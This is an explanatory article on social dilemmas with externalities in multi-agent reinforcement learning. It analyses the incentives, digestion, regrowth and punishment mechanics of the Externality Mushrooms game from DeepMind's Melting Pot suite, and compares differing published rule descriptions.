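# Negative-externality dilemmas in multi-agent learning, where helping the group does not pay the helper

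## Externalities, social dilemmas and learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it reward. One agent's actions often change the rewards others receive, an effect economists call an externality. Shovelling the snow outside a house helps passers-by, and driving into a crowded street slows the cars behind. In one family of games for learning agents, an action benefits the rest of the group but gives the agent that takes it little or no reward. The clearest example is Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in DeepMind's Melting Pot suite, where eating a blue mushroom rewards every player except the eater.

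The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, paired the externality with the internality, the effect of a person's choice on that person's own payoff. For a learning agent, an action's externality is its effect on the other agents' rewards, and its internality is its effect on the agent's own reward. A dilemma arises when the two have opposite signs and the externality is larger. Schelling opens with an ice-hockey player quoted in *Newsweek* in 1969, who thought it foolish to play without a helmet, went without because the others did, and supposed that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

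Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure how well the group does by the sum of everyone's payoffs, which they call utilitarian welfare. The sum is convenient for games, where every agent's reward comes in the same units, but it ignores how payoffs are distributed. Fifteen units for one player and none for four others count the same as three units each. Schelling was wary of such totals for people, since a case of rubella may be a nuisance to one person and a horror to another.

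A social dilemma arises when each person can gain by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) follows earlier work in dividing many-person dilemmas into two classes. In a public goods dilemma, an individual gives up something to provide a good that everyone shares, such as the yearly upkeep of an irrigation system. In a commons dilemma, an individual gains by taking from a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, and the taking depletes it for everyone. Free-riding means enjoying what others provide without contributing. Schelling's example is a lighthouse: if enough shipowners split the bill, the light is worth its price to each of them, but owners who paid nothing can use it just as well.

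The blue mushroom resembles a public good, except that the helper gets no share of the benefit and so loses more by helping. In a textbook public goods game, five players may each put a dollar into a fund, which triples the money and divides it equally among all five. A contributor gets back 60 cents of that dollar, a loss of 40 cents. If the fund left the contributor out of the division, the contributor would lose the whole dollar.

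Whether an externality is positive or negative depends on what the act is compared with. Eating a blue mushroom has a positive externality compared with eating nothing, while taking something for oneself looks like a harm to others if the alternative is helping them. Schelling noted in a footnote that when there are only two options, nobody can call the externality positive or negative until one option is treated as the status quo. The sensible baseline in these games is an agent that looks after itself, so an act that benefits others has a positive externality. The dilemma as a whole is still called "negative" because the helper bears a cost or gains nothing, and because the selfish choice leaves the group worse off than the helpful one would.

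### Five players, one choice each

Suppose five players simultaneously choose once between two acts. Taking gives the player 1 unit. Helping gives the player nothing and splits 3 units among the other four, 0.75 each. (The red and blue mushrooms have these values, but the mushroom game has many more rules.) Let *m* be the number of other players who help. A player receives 0.75*m* units from them whichever act the player chooses, so the player's total is 1 + 0.75*m* for taking and 0.75*m* for helping.

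| Others who help (*m*) | Payoff for taking | Payoff for helping | Welfare if this player takes | Welfare if this player helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 15 |

In every row, a player gets exactly 1 unit more by taking than by helping. Game theorists call taking dominant because it is the best choice whatever the others do. But a player who switches from taking to helping loses 1 unit and gives the others 3 in total, so the group gains 2. Each player gets 1 unit if nobody helps and 3 if everybody does, while a player who helps alone gets 0.

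The dilemma depends on the 3 units shared among the others as much as on the 1 unit the helper gives up. If the shared amount were only 1, helping would just transfer that unit from the helper to the four other players, and total welfare would stay at 5 whatever anyone did. Schelling identified this zero-sum case as the limit of the dilemma. If the shared amount were less than 1, helping would waste resources, and selfish players would serve the group best by not helping.

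Schelling also worked out the smallest number of helpers who would each do better than if nobody helped. He called this number *k*, and here it is three. Two helpers receive only 0.75 each, less than the 1 unit that everyone gets when all take. Three helpers receive 1.5 each, while the two players who stay out collect 3.25 each. The group may then stop growing. With three players bound to help, the remaining two would get 3 each if both joined, which is less than the 3.25 they already have. They therefore have no reason to make even a binding deal to join, although joining would raise total welfare from 11 to 15. Schelling noted more generally that a coalition large enough to benefit its members can leave the outsiders with no reason to form one of their own.

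Plotting the table gives what later writers call a Schelling diagram. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate, and two curves show what one further player gets by cooperating (the helpful choice) and by defecting (the selfish choice). Schelling added a dotted line for the total or average payoff. In the five-player example, the curves are parallel straight lines, with defection 1 unit above cooperation. Both rise because each additional cooperator benefits everyone.

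In real cases, the payoff lines are curved. The more other crews limit their whaling, the more whales an unrestrained ship can catch, so the gap between the curves widens and the temptation to defect grows with the number of cooperators. With the lighthouse, the gap narrows because each new subscriber reduces the share the next one pays. The total payoff also doesn't always peak when everybody cooperates. Schelling thought that the best number of people to vaccinate against smallpox was probably below the whole population, since the vaccine carried its own risk and the last few vaccinations added little protection. This leaves open the difficult question of who should go unvaccinated.

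### Fear and greed

A group can end up badly even when neither choice is dominant. A person may prefer to carry a weapon when everyone else is armed and to go without when nobody is. The payoff curves for the two choices then cross, and the group can settle with everyone armed or everyone unarmed. In Schelling's tow cable example, the curves cross the other way. A motorist does better to carry a cable when few others do, and to rely on other motorists when most of them carry one.

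In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call the two reasons to defect fear and greed, and illustrate them with three classic two-player games. Fear means that defecting is better than cooperating when the other player defects, and greed means that it is better when the other player cooperates. Both terms describe inequalities between payoffs, not an agent's feelings.

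| Game | All cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | All defect | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | both |
| Five-player example | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | both |

In the five-player example, the payoffs when none or all of the others help are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Taking gives a player 1 rather than 0 if no one else helps, and 4 rather than 3 if everyone else does. Convincing a player that the others will help therefore gives it no reason to help, whereas in a Stag Hunt that would be reason enough.

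Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to any number of players. Write C(*m*) for the payoff to cooperating and D(*m*) for the payoff to defecting when *m* of the other players cooperate. With *N* players in all, the game is a social dilemma if:

1. C(*N* − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting.
2. C(*N* − 1) > C(0): cooperating in company is better than cooperating alone.
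3. D(*m*) > C(*m*) when *m* is small (fear), or when *m* is large (greed), or both.

These conditions compare individual payoffs, not total welfare, so a case like Schelling's vaccination example, where welfare is highest when a few people stay unvaccinated, can satisfy them. Willis and colleagues' stricter definition requires that welfare rise whenever any agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others do; that each agent gain by defecting in at least one situation; and that all agents prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. The five-player example satisfies both definitions. More complex games may satisfy only one, so researchers can disagree about whether they are dilemmas.

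### From a choice to a learned policy

In the example, helping is a single action. In a video game, an agent helps by finding the mushroom, walking to it and eating it, which it may do often or rarely. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation in such settings comes in degrees and is a property of an agent's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. They called a game a sequential social dilemma if some policies count as cooperating and others as defecting, and the long-run payoffs to those policies satisfy the inequalities of a social dilemma.

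The mathematical frame is a Markov game. At each time step the world is in some state, for instance a particular arrangement of players and food on a grid. Each agent sees part of that state and picks an action, and the joint action determines, with some element of chance, the next state and a separate reward for every agent. Agent *i* tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

V*ᵢ* = E[ Σ*ₜ* γ*ᵗ* r*ᵢ*(s*ₜ*, a*ₜ*) ],

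where r*ᵢ* is its own reward, s*ₜ* the state, a*ₜ* the actions of all the agents at step *t*, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues used γ = 0.99 by default, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The rewards of the other agents appear nowhere in the formula. An agent trained on it is self-interested by construction, and an externality can influence its learning only by changing what happens to the agent itself later on.

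Most experiments on these games use independent learning, in which each agent updates its policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This assumption keeps the computation manageable, but it is false because the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. An independent learner can only learn, over many episodes, that some of its behaviour tends to precede better rewards. It does not reason that its own restraint might lead others to show restraint. A common algorithm for independent learning is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

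Payoffs alone do not determine how learning agents behave. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while after two hits. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are nearby. The researchers then matched aggressive or solitary policies against peaceful or cooperative ones and recorded the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. Both games yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The proposed explanation is that defection is harder to learn in Gathering, where it requires hitting a moving rival, while cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack, where it requires hunting as a pair.

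The same method produces Schelling diagrams for games where nobody can calculate the curves. Researchers obtain a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, mix them in every proportion, and average the rewards over many episodes. The resulting diagram depends on how they obtained the two sets. Hughes and colleagues altered the environment, for example by removing some agents' ability to contribute. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such games rebuilt to run fast on graphics processors, uses agents trained on the group's reward as cooperators and agents trained on their individual rewards as defectors.

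Measured diagrams can differ from what a game's designers expected. In Coop Mining, a lone player can dig iron for 1 unit, while gold gives 8 to each of two players who dig it together within three steps. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) compared the game to a Stag Hunt, which would make fear the obstacle to cooperation. Guo and colleagues found mainly greed, because cooperators neglect the iron and leave more of it for a defector. They found fear in their open version of Commons Harvest, an apple orchard in which a fully stripped patch never regrows. Cooperating there earns more than defecting when everyone else cooperates, but a single defector who picks the last apples severely cuts what the others earn.

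### Credit assignment and delay

A learning agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused a reward. This is the credit assignment problem, and the presence of other agents makes it harder. When the five players play repeatedly, each receives 0.75 whenever another player helps, regardless of its own action, and the algorithm gives that action some of the credit. These errors average out over enough episodes, but until then they add noise to the learning signal. Training every agent on the group's total reward removes the conflict of interest but makes the noise worse, as Guo and colleagues point out, because each agent's own actions then account for only a small part of its reward. One known result is the "lazy agent", which contributes nothing but still receives the group's reward.

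The other difficulty is that the harm is delayed. Hughes and colleagues define an intertemporal social dilemma as a sequential one in which defecting is an individual's best policy over the next few steps, but the damage to the group builds up over a longer period. In their everyday example, people who idle in summer instead of filling a common food store enjoy the rest, but hunger follows in winter. An agent must connect an immediate reward with a loss many steps later, and learning this connection is slow and error-prone.

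Experiments in Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, suggest that the timing of a penalty matters. Ordinary self-interested agents failed to find good outcomes. When researchers gave agents an extra penalty for earning more than others, two agents in groups of five cleaned steadily, but delaying the penalty removed the benefit. In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that discounted the future less defected more readily. In Gathering, the likely reason is that the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed.

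Agapiou and colleagues class Externality Mushrooms as a sequential dilemma but not an intertemporal one, because eating a mushroom affects the other players immediately. The formal definition given by Hughes and colleagues uses a slightly different criterion, whether selfishness is advantageous in the short run. By that definition, a repeated version of the five-player example would be intertemporal even though none of its effects are delayed. The delay before an action affects others is the more useful criterion for a learning agent, because it bears directly on credit assignment. In the mushroom game, rewards are immediate, but regrowth is delayed, and what players eat now affects which mushrooms appear later.

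## The rules of the mushroom game

Externality Mushrooms puts five players on a grid where mushrooms of four colours grow. A player moves to a mushroom and eats it, and its colour determines who receives a reward. The standard moves in the Melting Pot suite are stepping forwards, backwards or sideways and turning left or right.

Each player sees only a window of 11 by 11 cells, covering its own row, nine rows in front, one behind, and five columns to either side. Agapiou and colleagues draw each cell as 8 by 8 pixels, so an agent's input at each step is an 88 by 88 pixel colour image. The image does not show what each kind of mushroom does, so an agent has to learn from its rewards that eating red mushrooms gives it a reward but eating blue ones does not. Some of its rewards come from mushrooms that other players ate outside its window.

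In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents that differed in how much weight they gave to other players' rewards. They report that an episode of the game lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 20% chance of ending at every hundredth step. The average episode is therefore about 1,500 steps long, and players cannot know in advance which step will be the last.

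### What each mushroom pays

With five players, the rewards at the moment of eating are as follows.

| Mushroom | Designers' label | To the eater | To each other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | fize | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | hihe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | zife | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Orange | nize | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Eating an orange mushroom also destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25. In a game with *N* players, eating a green mushroom gives every player a reward of 2/*N*, and eating a blue one gives every player except the eater 3/(*N* − 1).

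A player who eats green instead of red gives up 0.6 and gives the other four players a total of 1.6, so eating green works like contributing to an ordinary public fund. Red and blue have the same payoffs as taking and helping in the earlier five-player example.

The labels use Schelling's terms "internality" and "externality". Fize stands for full internality and zero externality, hihe for half internality and half externality, zife for zero internality and full externality, and nize for negative internality and zero externality. Two of the labels are inexact. The eater of a green (hihe) mushroom gets a fifth of its reward, not half. The orange (nize) mushroom has zero externality only when counting immediate rewards, because it destroys red mushrooms that other players could have eaten.

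The immediate feedback that Agapiou and colleagues ascribe to the game comes from these rewards. When someone eats a blue mushroom, the other four players each receive their 0.75 in the same step. Players feel the damage from an orange mushroom only later, when they find fewer red ones to eat.

### Digestion, spoilage and regrowth

After eating, a player may have to stand still while it digests. It cannot look for food during that time, so a mushroom that takes long to digest is worth less to its eater than its listed reward. The published rules do not exclude digesting players from shared rewards, so these players should still collect their share whenever someone else eats a green or blue mushroom.

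Uneaten mushrooms spoil after a fixed number of steps and disappear from the map. New ones appear only because players eat existing ones, and Madhushani and colleagues describe this in terms of spores. Eating a red, green or blue mushroom releases three red spores, each with a 25% chance of growing into a mushroom. Eating green or blue also releases three green spores, each with a 40% chance, and eating blue releases one blue spore with a 60% chance. An orange mushroom always leaves another orange one behind. Multiplying spores by chances gives the average number of new mushrooms per mushroom eaten:

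| Mushroom eaten | New red | New green | New blue | All colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Green | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Blue | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.55 |

Players who eat only red mushrooms thus reduce the supply, while those who eat green or blue add to it. This changes which colours are worth eating over a whole episode. Blue mushrooms die out most easily, because each one eaten is replaced by only 0.6 new blue ones on average, uneaten ones spoil, and neither red nor green mushrooms release blue spores. Under the published rules, blue mushrooms cannot return once the last one is gone. Green mushrooms more than replace themselves as long as players eat them before they spoil.

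Agapiou and colleagues give the same percentages but not the number of spores. The account by Madhushani and colleagues, with three spores, probably holds for both descriptions. Agapiou and colleagues write that in one of their test groups, players who prefer green eat enough of it to prevent the mushrooms from running out while the others eat only red, which three spores would allow. If the percentages instead meant that each colour gets a single chance to regrow, a green mushroom would leave 0.65 new mushrooms on average and a red one 0.25, so eating either would shrink the stock.

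### Where the published versions disagree

The two descriptions of the Melting Pot game differ on other points, and Guo and colleagues changed the rules further for SocialJax.

| Rule | Agapiou and colleagues | Madhushani and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to digest red, green, blue | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 10, 15 | 10, 15, 20 |
| Steps to digest orange | not given | 15 | not given |
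| Steps until red, green, blue spoil | 75, 100, 200 | 200, 100, 75 | not given |
| Steps until orange spoils | not given | never spoils | not given |
| Chance of regrowth for red, green, blue, orange | 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 1 |
| Spores | not given | 3 red, 3 green, 1 blue, 1 orange | not given |
| Eating these lets red regrow | any colour | red, green or blue | any colour |
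| Reward from eating orange | −0.1 to the eater | −0.1 to the eater | −0.2 to every player |
| Effect of orange on red | destroys each with probability 0.25 | destroys each with probability 0.25 | none described |

The first two columns disagree, which is odd because Madhushani and colleagues write that they used the Melting Pot 2.0 games without modification, and several people, including Madhushani and Leibo, worked on both papers. Either one description is wrong or someone changed the program between the two papers. The spoilage times look like a mix-up, since the same three numbers appear in reverse order, but a mix-up like that cannot explain the digestion times.

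Madhushani and colleagues give more detail, including the spores and the digestion of orange mushrooms, which is some reason to think they worked from the program itself. But their text also has a slip. It gives 2/5 as the total reward for a green mushroom and 3/4 as the total for a blue one, with the 3/4 divided among the other four players. Everywhere else, those figures are the reward for each player. Their extra detail is therefore weak evidence for their digestion times.

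The differences are large enough to matter. A player who ate only blue mushrooms, and always had the next one within reach, could eat about 90 in 1,000 steps if digestion took 10 steps, about 60 if it took 15, and about 50 if it took 20. The order of spoilage also matters, because players have far more time to find a blue mushroom that lasts 200 steps than one that vanishes after 75, and a colour that depends on being eaten to survive is sensitive to that difference.

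SocialJax adds 10 steps to each of the digestion times given by Agapiou and colleagues, so a red mushroom takes 10 steps, a green one 15 and a blue one 20. In both descriptions of the Melting Pot game, a player who finds several red mushrooms together can eat them one after another, but in SocialJax it has to stand still for 10 steps after each. Guo and colleagues also replaced the pixel picture with a grid of numbers, one for each kind of object, so the agent does not have to recognise objects from pixels. SocialJax results therefore apply to a related game, and its scores are not comparable with those from Melting Pot.

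For the studies that used Melting Pot itself, the program matters more than either description. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* is public code for more than 50 games, with scripts that let a person play Clean Up and some other games by keyboard. The developers planned to keep maintaining and extending it, so a paper that names only the suite may not identify a single set of numbers. BenchMARL, a library for comparing multi-agent learning algorithms, also includes the mushroom game under the full name Agapiou and colleagues gave it, Externality Mushrooms: Dense.

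Willis and colleagues ran their experiments on a public copy of the Melting Pot code that they modified. They fixed every episode at 2,000 steps and shrank each cell of the view to a single pixel, which cuts the input from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11. Guo and colleagues report that all the academic entrants in a 2023 Melting Pot contest made the same reduction. Willis and colleagues' full game has five players, and orange mushrooms destroy red ones, as in the original, but they don't give times for digestion or spoilage. Their agents presumably faced whatever times were in the public program when they copied it. It is unclear from the papers whether a blue mushroom froze those agents for 10 or 15 steps, so any conclusion about the reward lost to freezing has to hold for both.

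### Spite, punishment and the orange mushroom

An orange mushroom gives no reward to any agent. The agent that eats it loses 0.1 and, according to Madhushani and colleagues, stands still for 15 steps, so a self-interested agent has no immediate reason to eat one. An agent might still eat one out of spite, accepting a loss to harm others for no gain, or as punishment, harming those who behave badly so that they stop. Willis and colleagues call the orange mushroom a punishment mechanism.

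A player can do a lot of damage by eating an orange mushroom and lose little itself. If there are 20 red mushrooms on the map, eating one orange mushroom destroys five of them on average. The eater loses 0.1 units of reward, while the players together lose up to 5 units of future reward, or less if some of those red mushrooms would have spoiled uneaten. Players can keep doing this because an orange mushroom always grows back. Eating five in quick succession would leave about 24% of the red mushrooms, not counting any that regrew in the meantime.

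Eating an orange mushroom is a poorly targeted punishment, though, because it can't be directed at a particular player. Whoever would have eaten the most red mushrooms loses the most, but a player who usually eats blue and occasionally eats red also loses something, as does the player who ate the orange one. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing game in the same suite, a player can fire a beam at a particular opponent. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it, and a second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 units of reward and removes the target for another 25 steps.

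For the threat to deter a learning agent, the agent would have to connect its own red meals with a shortage that another player caused some time later, possibly out of sight, which is a hard credit assignment problem. The orange mushroom could still change behaviour more crudely by reducing the red on the map, so that players who want to eat have to turn to green and blue, whether or not they understand why. In the example, the group would need to eat about three extra green mushrooms to make up for the five lost red ones.

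Punishing in this way also helps the group but hurts the punisher. If the others switch to green and blue mushrooms, all five players benefit, but only the one who ate the orange mushroom loses the 0.1 and stands still, so each player would rather someone else did it.

In SocialJax, the orange mushroom does not have even this use. Eating one lowers every player's reward by 0.2, including the eater's, so a group of five loses 1 unit in total and players who eat red lose no more than those who eat blue. It also doesn't help an agent that aims only to finish ahead of the others, because everyone loses the same amount.

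## How freezing and regrowth change the incentives

The rewards listed for the four colours are for eating one mushroom. Over a whole episode, a player also loses time while it digests, and what it eats determines what grows back. Either effect can change which colour is best for the player or for the group. The figures in this section are rough calculations from the published rules, not experimental results, and they leave out the orange mushroom.

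### The cost of standing still

Suppose a player takes *k* steps to reach its next mushroom and *d* steps to digest it. If eating the mushroom gives the five players *T* units in total, the player adds

*T* / (*k* + *d*)

units to welfare per step. Putting the eater's own reward in place of *T* gives the rate at which it earns for itself. The formula assumes that every colour is equally far away and that there is always another mushroom to walk to. The table shows the contribution to welfare per step when *k* is 4, and the distances at which green and blue do better than red.

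| Digestion times for red, green, blue | Red | Green | Blue | Green beats red if | Blue beats red if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 (Agapiou and colleagues) | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.214 | *k* > 5 | *k* > 5 |
| 0, 10, 15 (Madhushani and colleagues) | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.158 | *k* > 10 | *k* > 7.5 |
| 10, 15, 20 (Guo and colleagues) | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.125 | always | always |

In the middle row, green adds more than red when 2/(*k* + 10) is greater than 1/*k*, so *k* must be above 10. Blue adds more than red when 3/(*k* + 15) is greater than 1/*k*, so *k* must be above 7.5.

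A player loses a lot by freezing when food is close, because it could have eaten many red mushrooms in the meantime. A blue mushroom that takes 4 steps to reach and 15 to digest uses up 19 steps, enough time to eat 4.75 reds. The player gives up 4.75 units so that the others can have 3. The one-choice example with five players counted only 1 of these units, for the red mushroom the helper could have eaten instead. The other 3.75 units are the loss from freezing, which is *d*/*k* when red mushrooms take no time to digest.

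If all five players eat the same colour, each earns the rate in the table. With *k* at 4 and either set of Melting Pot times, a group that eats only red earns 0.25 per player per step, more than a group that eats only green or only blue. The game therefore fails the first condition in the definition by Hughes and colleagues, that everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect. On a dense map with plenty of red mushrooms, selfish eating is best for both the eater and the group, and there is no dilemma until the red mushrooms start to run out.

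In SocialJax, red mushrooms also freeze their eater. A blue mushroom takes 24 steps and a red one 14, so the player gives up only about 1.7 reds to provide 3 units. The incentives depend on the difference in freezing time between the choices. In the two-player resource games that Madhushani and colleagues also used, players freeze for 16 steps after every interaction, whatever they chose, so the delay slows the game without favouring cooperation or defection.

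The distance between mushrooms depends on the map and changes as players eat. If mushrooms grow at random on open ground, the nearest one is typically about 4 steps away when an area the size of a player's 11 by 11 window holds two on average, and about 10 steps away when two out of three such areas are empty. The word "Dense" in the game's full name suggests short distances, at least at the start of an episode.

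Mushrooms of different colours are rarely equally far away, and a short detour can be worthwhile when a long one is not. Suppose red mushrooms are 4 steps apart, so eating them adds 0.25 units of welfare per step. If a blue mushroom takes 10 steps to digest, it adds more per step than the next red only when it is less than 2 steps away. If it takes 15, even a blue mushroom in the next cell adds less, since 3 units over 16 steps is about 0.19 per step.

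In all these thresholds, a red mushroom that the frozen player did not eat counts as a loss to the group. That is reasonable while there are more reds than the players can eat. Once reds are scarce, another player will eat the one that the frozen player missed, so the group loses little or nothing. The frozen player still loses its unit, which brings back the conflict of interest between the helper and the group.

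### Regrowth as a branching process

A branching process is a model of a population in which each member leaves a random number of offspring, independently of the others. Whether the population survives depends mainly on the average number of offspring. If the average is below 1, the population eventually dies out. If it is above 1, the population may die out by chance early on, but otherwise it keeps growing. A mushroom's offspring are the new mushrooms that sprout when a player eats it.

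On the spore counts given by Madhushani and colleagues, a red mushroom leaves 0.75 new reds on average, and none at all 42% of the time. If a map starts with 20 red mushrooms and the players eat nothing else, the next generations number about 15, 11 and 8. The total number eaten per starting mushroom is

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 4,

so the group eats 80 reds and then has nothing left.

Five players who each find a red mushroom every 4 steps would eat those 80 in 64 steps. A real group would take longer because the remaining mushrooms get further apart, but an episode lasts at least 1,000 steps. Each player would earn 16 units early on and nothing afterwards. If a fifth of the red mushrooms spoil before anyone reaches them, players eat only two per starting mushroom instead of four.

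Each green mushroom eaten produces an average of 1.2 new ones, so green mushrooms can sustain themselves. A single green mushroom and its descendants still have a 56% chance of dying out, even if players eat every one of them in time. With ten green mushrooms at the start, the chance that all ten lines die out is below 1%.

The green stock stops growing when space runs out or too many mushrooms spoil. In both Melting Pot descriptions, green mushrooms spoil after 100 steps. Players have to eat at least five of every six before they spoil, or the stock shrinks. With *k* at 4 and a digestion time of 10, five players who eat only green eat about 36 in 100 steps. About 43 new ones grow as a result, and none lasts longer than 100 steps, so the group cannot maintain a stock much above 43. With a digestion time of 5, the limit is about 67.

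A group can sustain its food supply if one meal in four is green. Each green mushroom eaten leaves 0.75 reds, and each of those starts a line of four reds, so players can eat three reds for every green without exhausting the supply. With *k* at 4 and a digestion time of 10, one green and three reds take 26 steps and add 5 units to welfare, or 0.19 units per step for each player. This is below the 0.25 of a group that eats only red, but the mixed group can keep eating after the other has run out of reds. In the example with 20 starting reds, the mixed group overtakes the red-eating group's final total of 80 after about 83 steps. This time is proportional to the starting stock, so with 100 reds it would be about 420 steps, still well within an episode.

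Eating a blue mushroom produces an average of only 0.6 new blues, so players can eat just 2.5 blues for each one present at the start. Even a group that cares only about total welfare therefore cannot rely on blue mushrooms for long. Blue mushrooms are also useful over the whole episode because eating them produces green ones. The 2.5 blues from one starting mushroom directly produce three greens, and they can bring green back after the last green mushroom has gone.

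### What regrowth is worth to the eater

Regrowth gives a self-interested player a reason to eat mushrooms other than red, because the player will later benefit from some of the new ones. Suppose that players eat all the new mushrooms and that each of the five players is equally likely to eat any given one. A new red is then worth 0.2 units on average to the original eater, who has a one-in-five chance of eating it. A new green is worth 0.4 whoever eats it. A new blue is worth 0.6 on average, because the original eater receives 0.75 when someone else eats it, which happens four times in five.

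Counting one generation of offspring, eating a red mushroom is worth 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1.15 units, and eating a green one is worth 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 1.03 units. Repeating the calculation for later generations gives the following totals.

| Mushroom eaten | At once | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Green | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.90 | 3.03 |
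| Blue | 0.00 | 0.99 | 2.45 | 4.46 |

Red is slightly ahead after one generation, but green and blue overtake it after two. Red's value never exceeds 1.6. The values for green and blue keep rising because the green stock keeps growing in this simple model, so their later figures are too high for a map with limited space.

All three colours release the same number of red spores, so red offspring don't affect the comparison. Green overtakes red only because players eat its green offspring. If everyone eats only red from then on and the green mushrooms spoil, eating a green mushroom is worth 1.0 to the eater in the long run and eating a red one is worth 1.6, the same gap of 0.6 as at the moment of eating. Over two generations, players need to eat about 60% of the green offspring for green to match red. The high value of blue is even more doubtful, because it partly depends on other players eating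 blue mushrooms that give them no reward.

Freezing delays when eating green overtakes eating red. With *k* at 4, a player could eat 3.5 reds in the time one green takes if digestion lasts 10, or 2.25 reds if digestion lasts 5. Green then needs five generations to overtake the reds in the first case and four in the second, where it is almost level after three. These comparisons assume that the player would have found all those reds.

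Discounting also affects which mushroom is worth more to its eater. At the factor of 0.99 per step that Leibo and colleagues used, if each generation takes 50 steps to sprout and be eaten, a green mushroom is worth 2.07 units to its eater over all future generations and a red one 1.17. At 100 steps per generation, green is worth only 0.85 and red 1.08. Once freezing at *k* = 4 is included, red is ahead even with the shorter generations, because 2.25 reds are worth about 2.6 units, compared with 2.07 for one green. Settling on red could therefore be the correct choice for a self-interested learner on a dense map, given its training objective.

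The calculation overstates the benefit of eating a green mushroom in one respect, because it credits the eater with everything that grows afterward even if another player would have eaten the same mushroom a moment later. In that case, the first player would have received its 0.4 units and its share of the offspring without freezing. Eating green mushrooms is therefore worth most to a player when nobody else is eating them.

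### One volunteer among five

Suppose that some players eat only green mushrooms and the others eat only red, and that the initial stock of reds is gone. With *k* at 4 and a digestion time of 10, each green-eater eats one green every 14 steps, and there are enough greens to keep it supplied. Each green eaten leads to three reds in total, which the red-eaters share equally, though no red-eater can eat more than one every 4 steps. The table shows one additional player's long-run earnings per 100 steps.

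| Others who eat green | This player eats green | This player eats red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 14.3 | 36.4 |

If nobody else eats green, eating it is the selfish choice, because otherwise the map ends up empty. If at least one other player eats green, eating red yields more. One player will probably eat green and get 2.9 units, while the other four get 8.2 each. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which each player wants someone else to give way but does badly if nobody does. With a digestion time of 5, the amounts are higher, but the best choice in each row stays the same.

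One player who eats only green mushrooms is enough to keep mushrooms growing, but the group then earns far less than it could. The five players together earn about 36 units per 100 steps with one green-eater, 93 with three and 71 with five. The total falls beyond three because green-eaters leave red mushrooms uneaten. Regrowth therefore gives self-interested players a reason to provide some of the public good, but well short of the amount that would maximize the group's earnings.

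Madhushani and colleagues also compare the game to Chicken, but give no calculation. They write that when everyone else eats red, the selfish strategy is to eat green, because the mushrooms would otherwise run out. Agapiou and colleagues likewise expect that a newcomer among four red-eaters must mix red and green, and will probably earn less than the red-eaters do. Guo and colleagues list their version under Chicken too, but the curves they measured show fear, meaning that defecting pays when others defect, which is the opposite of what happens in Chicken. In their version red mushrooms freeze the eater, and their curves compare whole trained policies instead of fixed diets, so the result doesn't refute the calculation for Melting Pot, though it does show that the Chicken label should not be taken for granted.

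Timing is also a problem because green mushrooms spoil after 100 steps, so a player can't always wait for the reds to run out before eating green. At the fastest pace in the example, five players would eat 125 reds in 100 steps, the full yield of about 31 starting mushrooms. With fewer starting mushrooms, a player could eat its share of the reds and then switch to green, but with more, somebody has to eat green while red is still plentiful, which is when a player loses the most reward by being frozen. An agent exploring by trial and error would have to accept this loss well before the benefit appeared.

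### If each colour gets only one chance to regrow

The wording in the paper by Agapiou and colleagues also allows the single-chance reading, in which eating a mushroom produces at most one new mushroom of each eligible colour. Every colour then dies out, whatever the players eat. Players can eat about 1.3 reds for each starting red and 1.7 greens for each starting green, not counting those that grow when players eat other colours.

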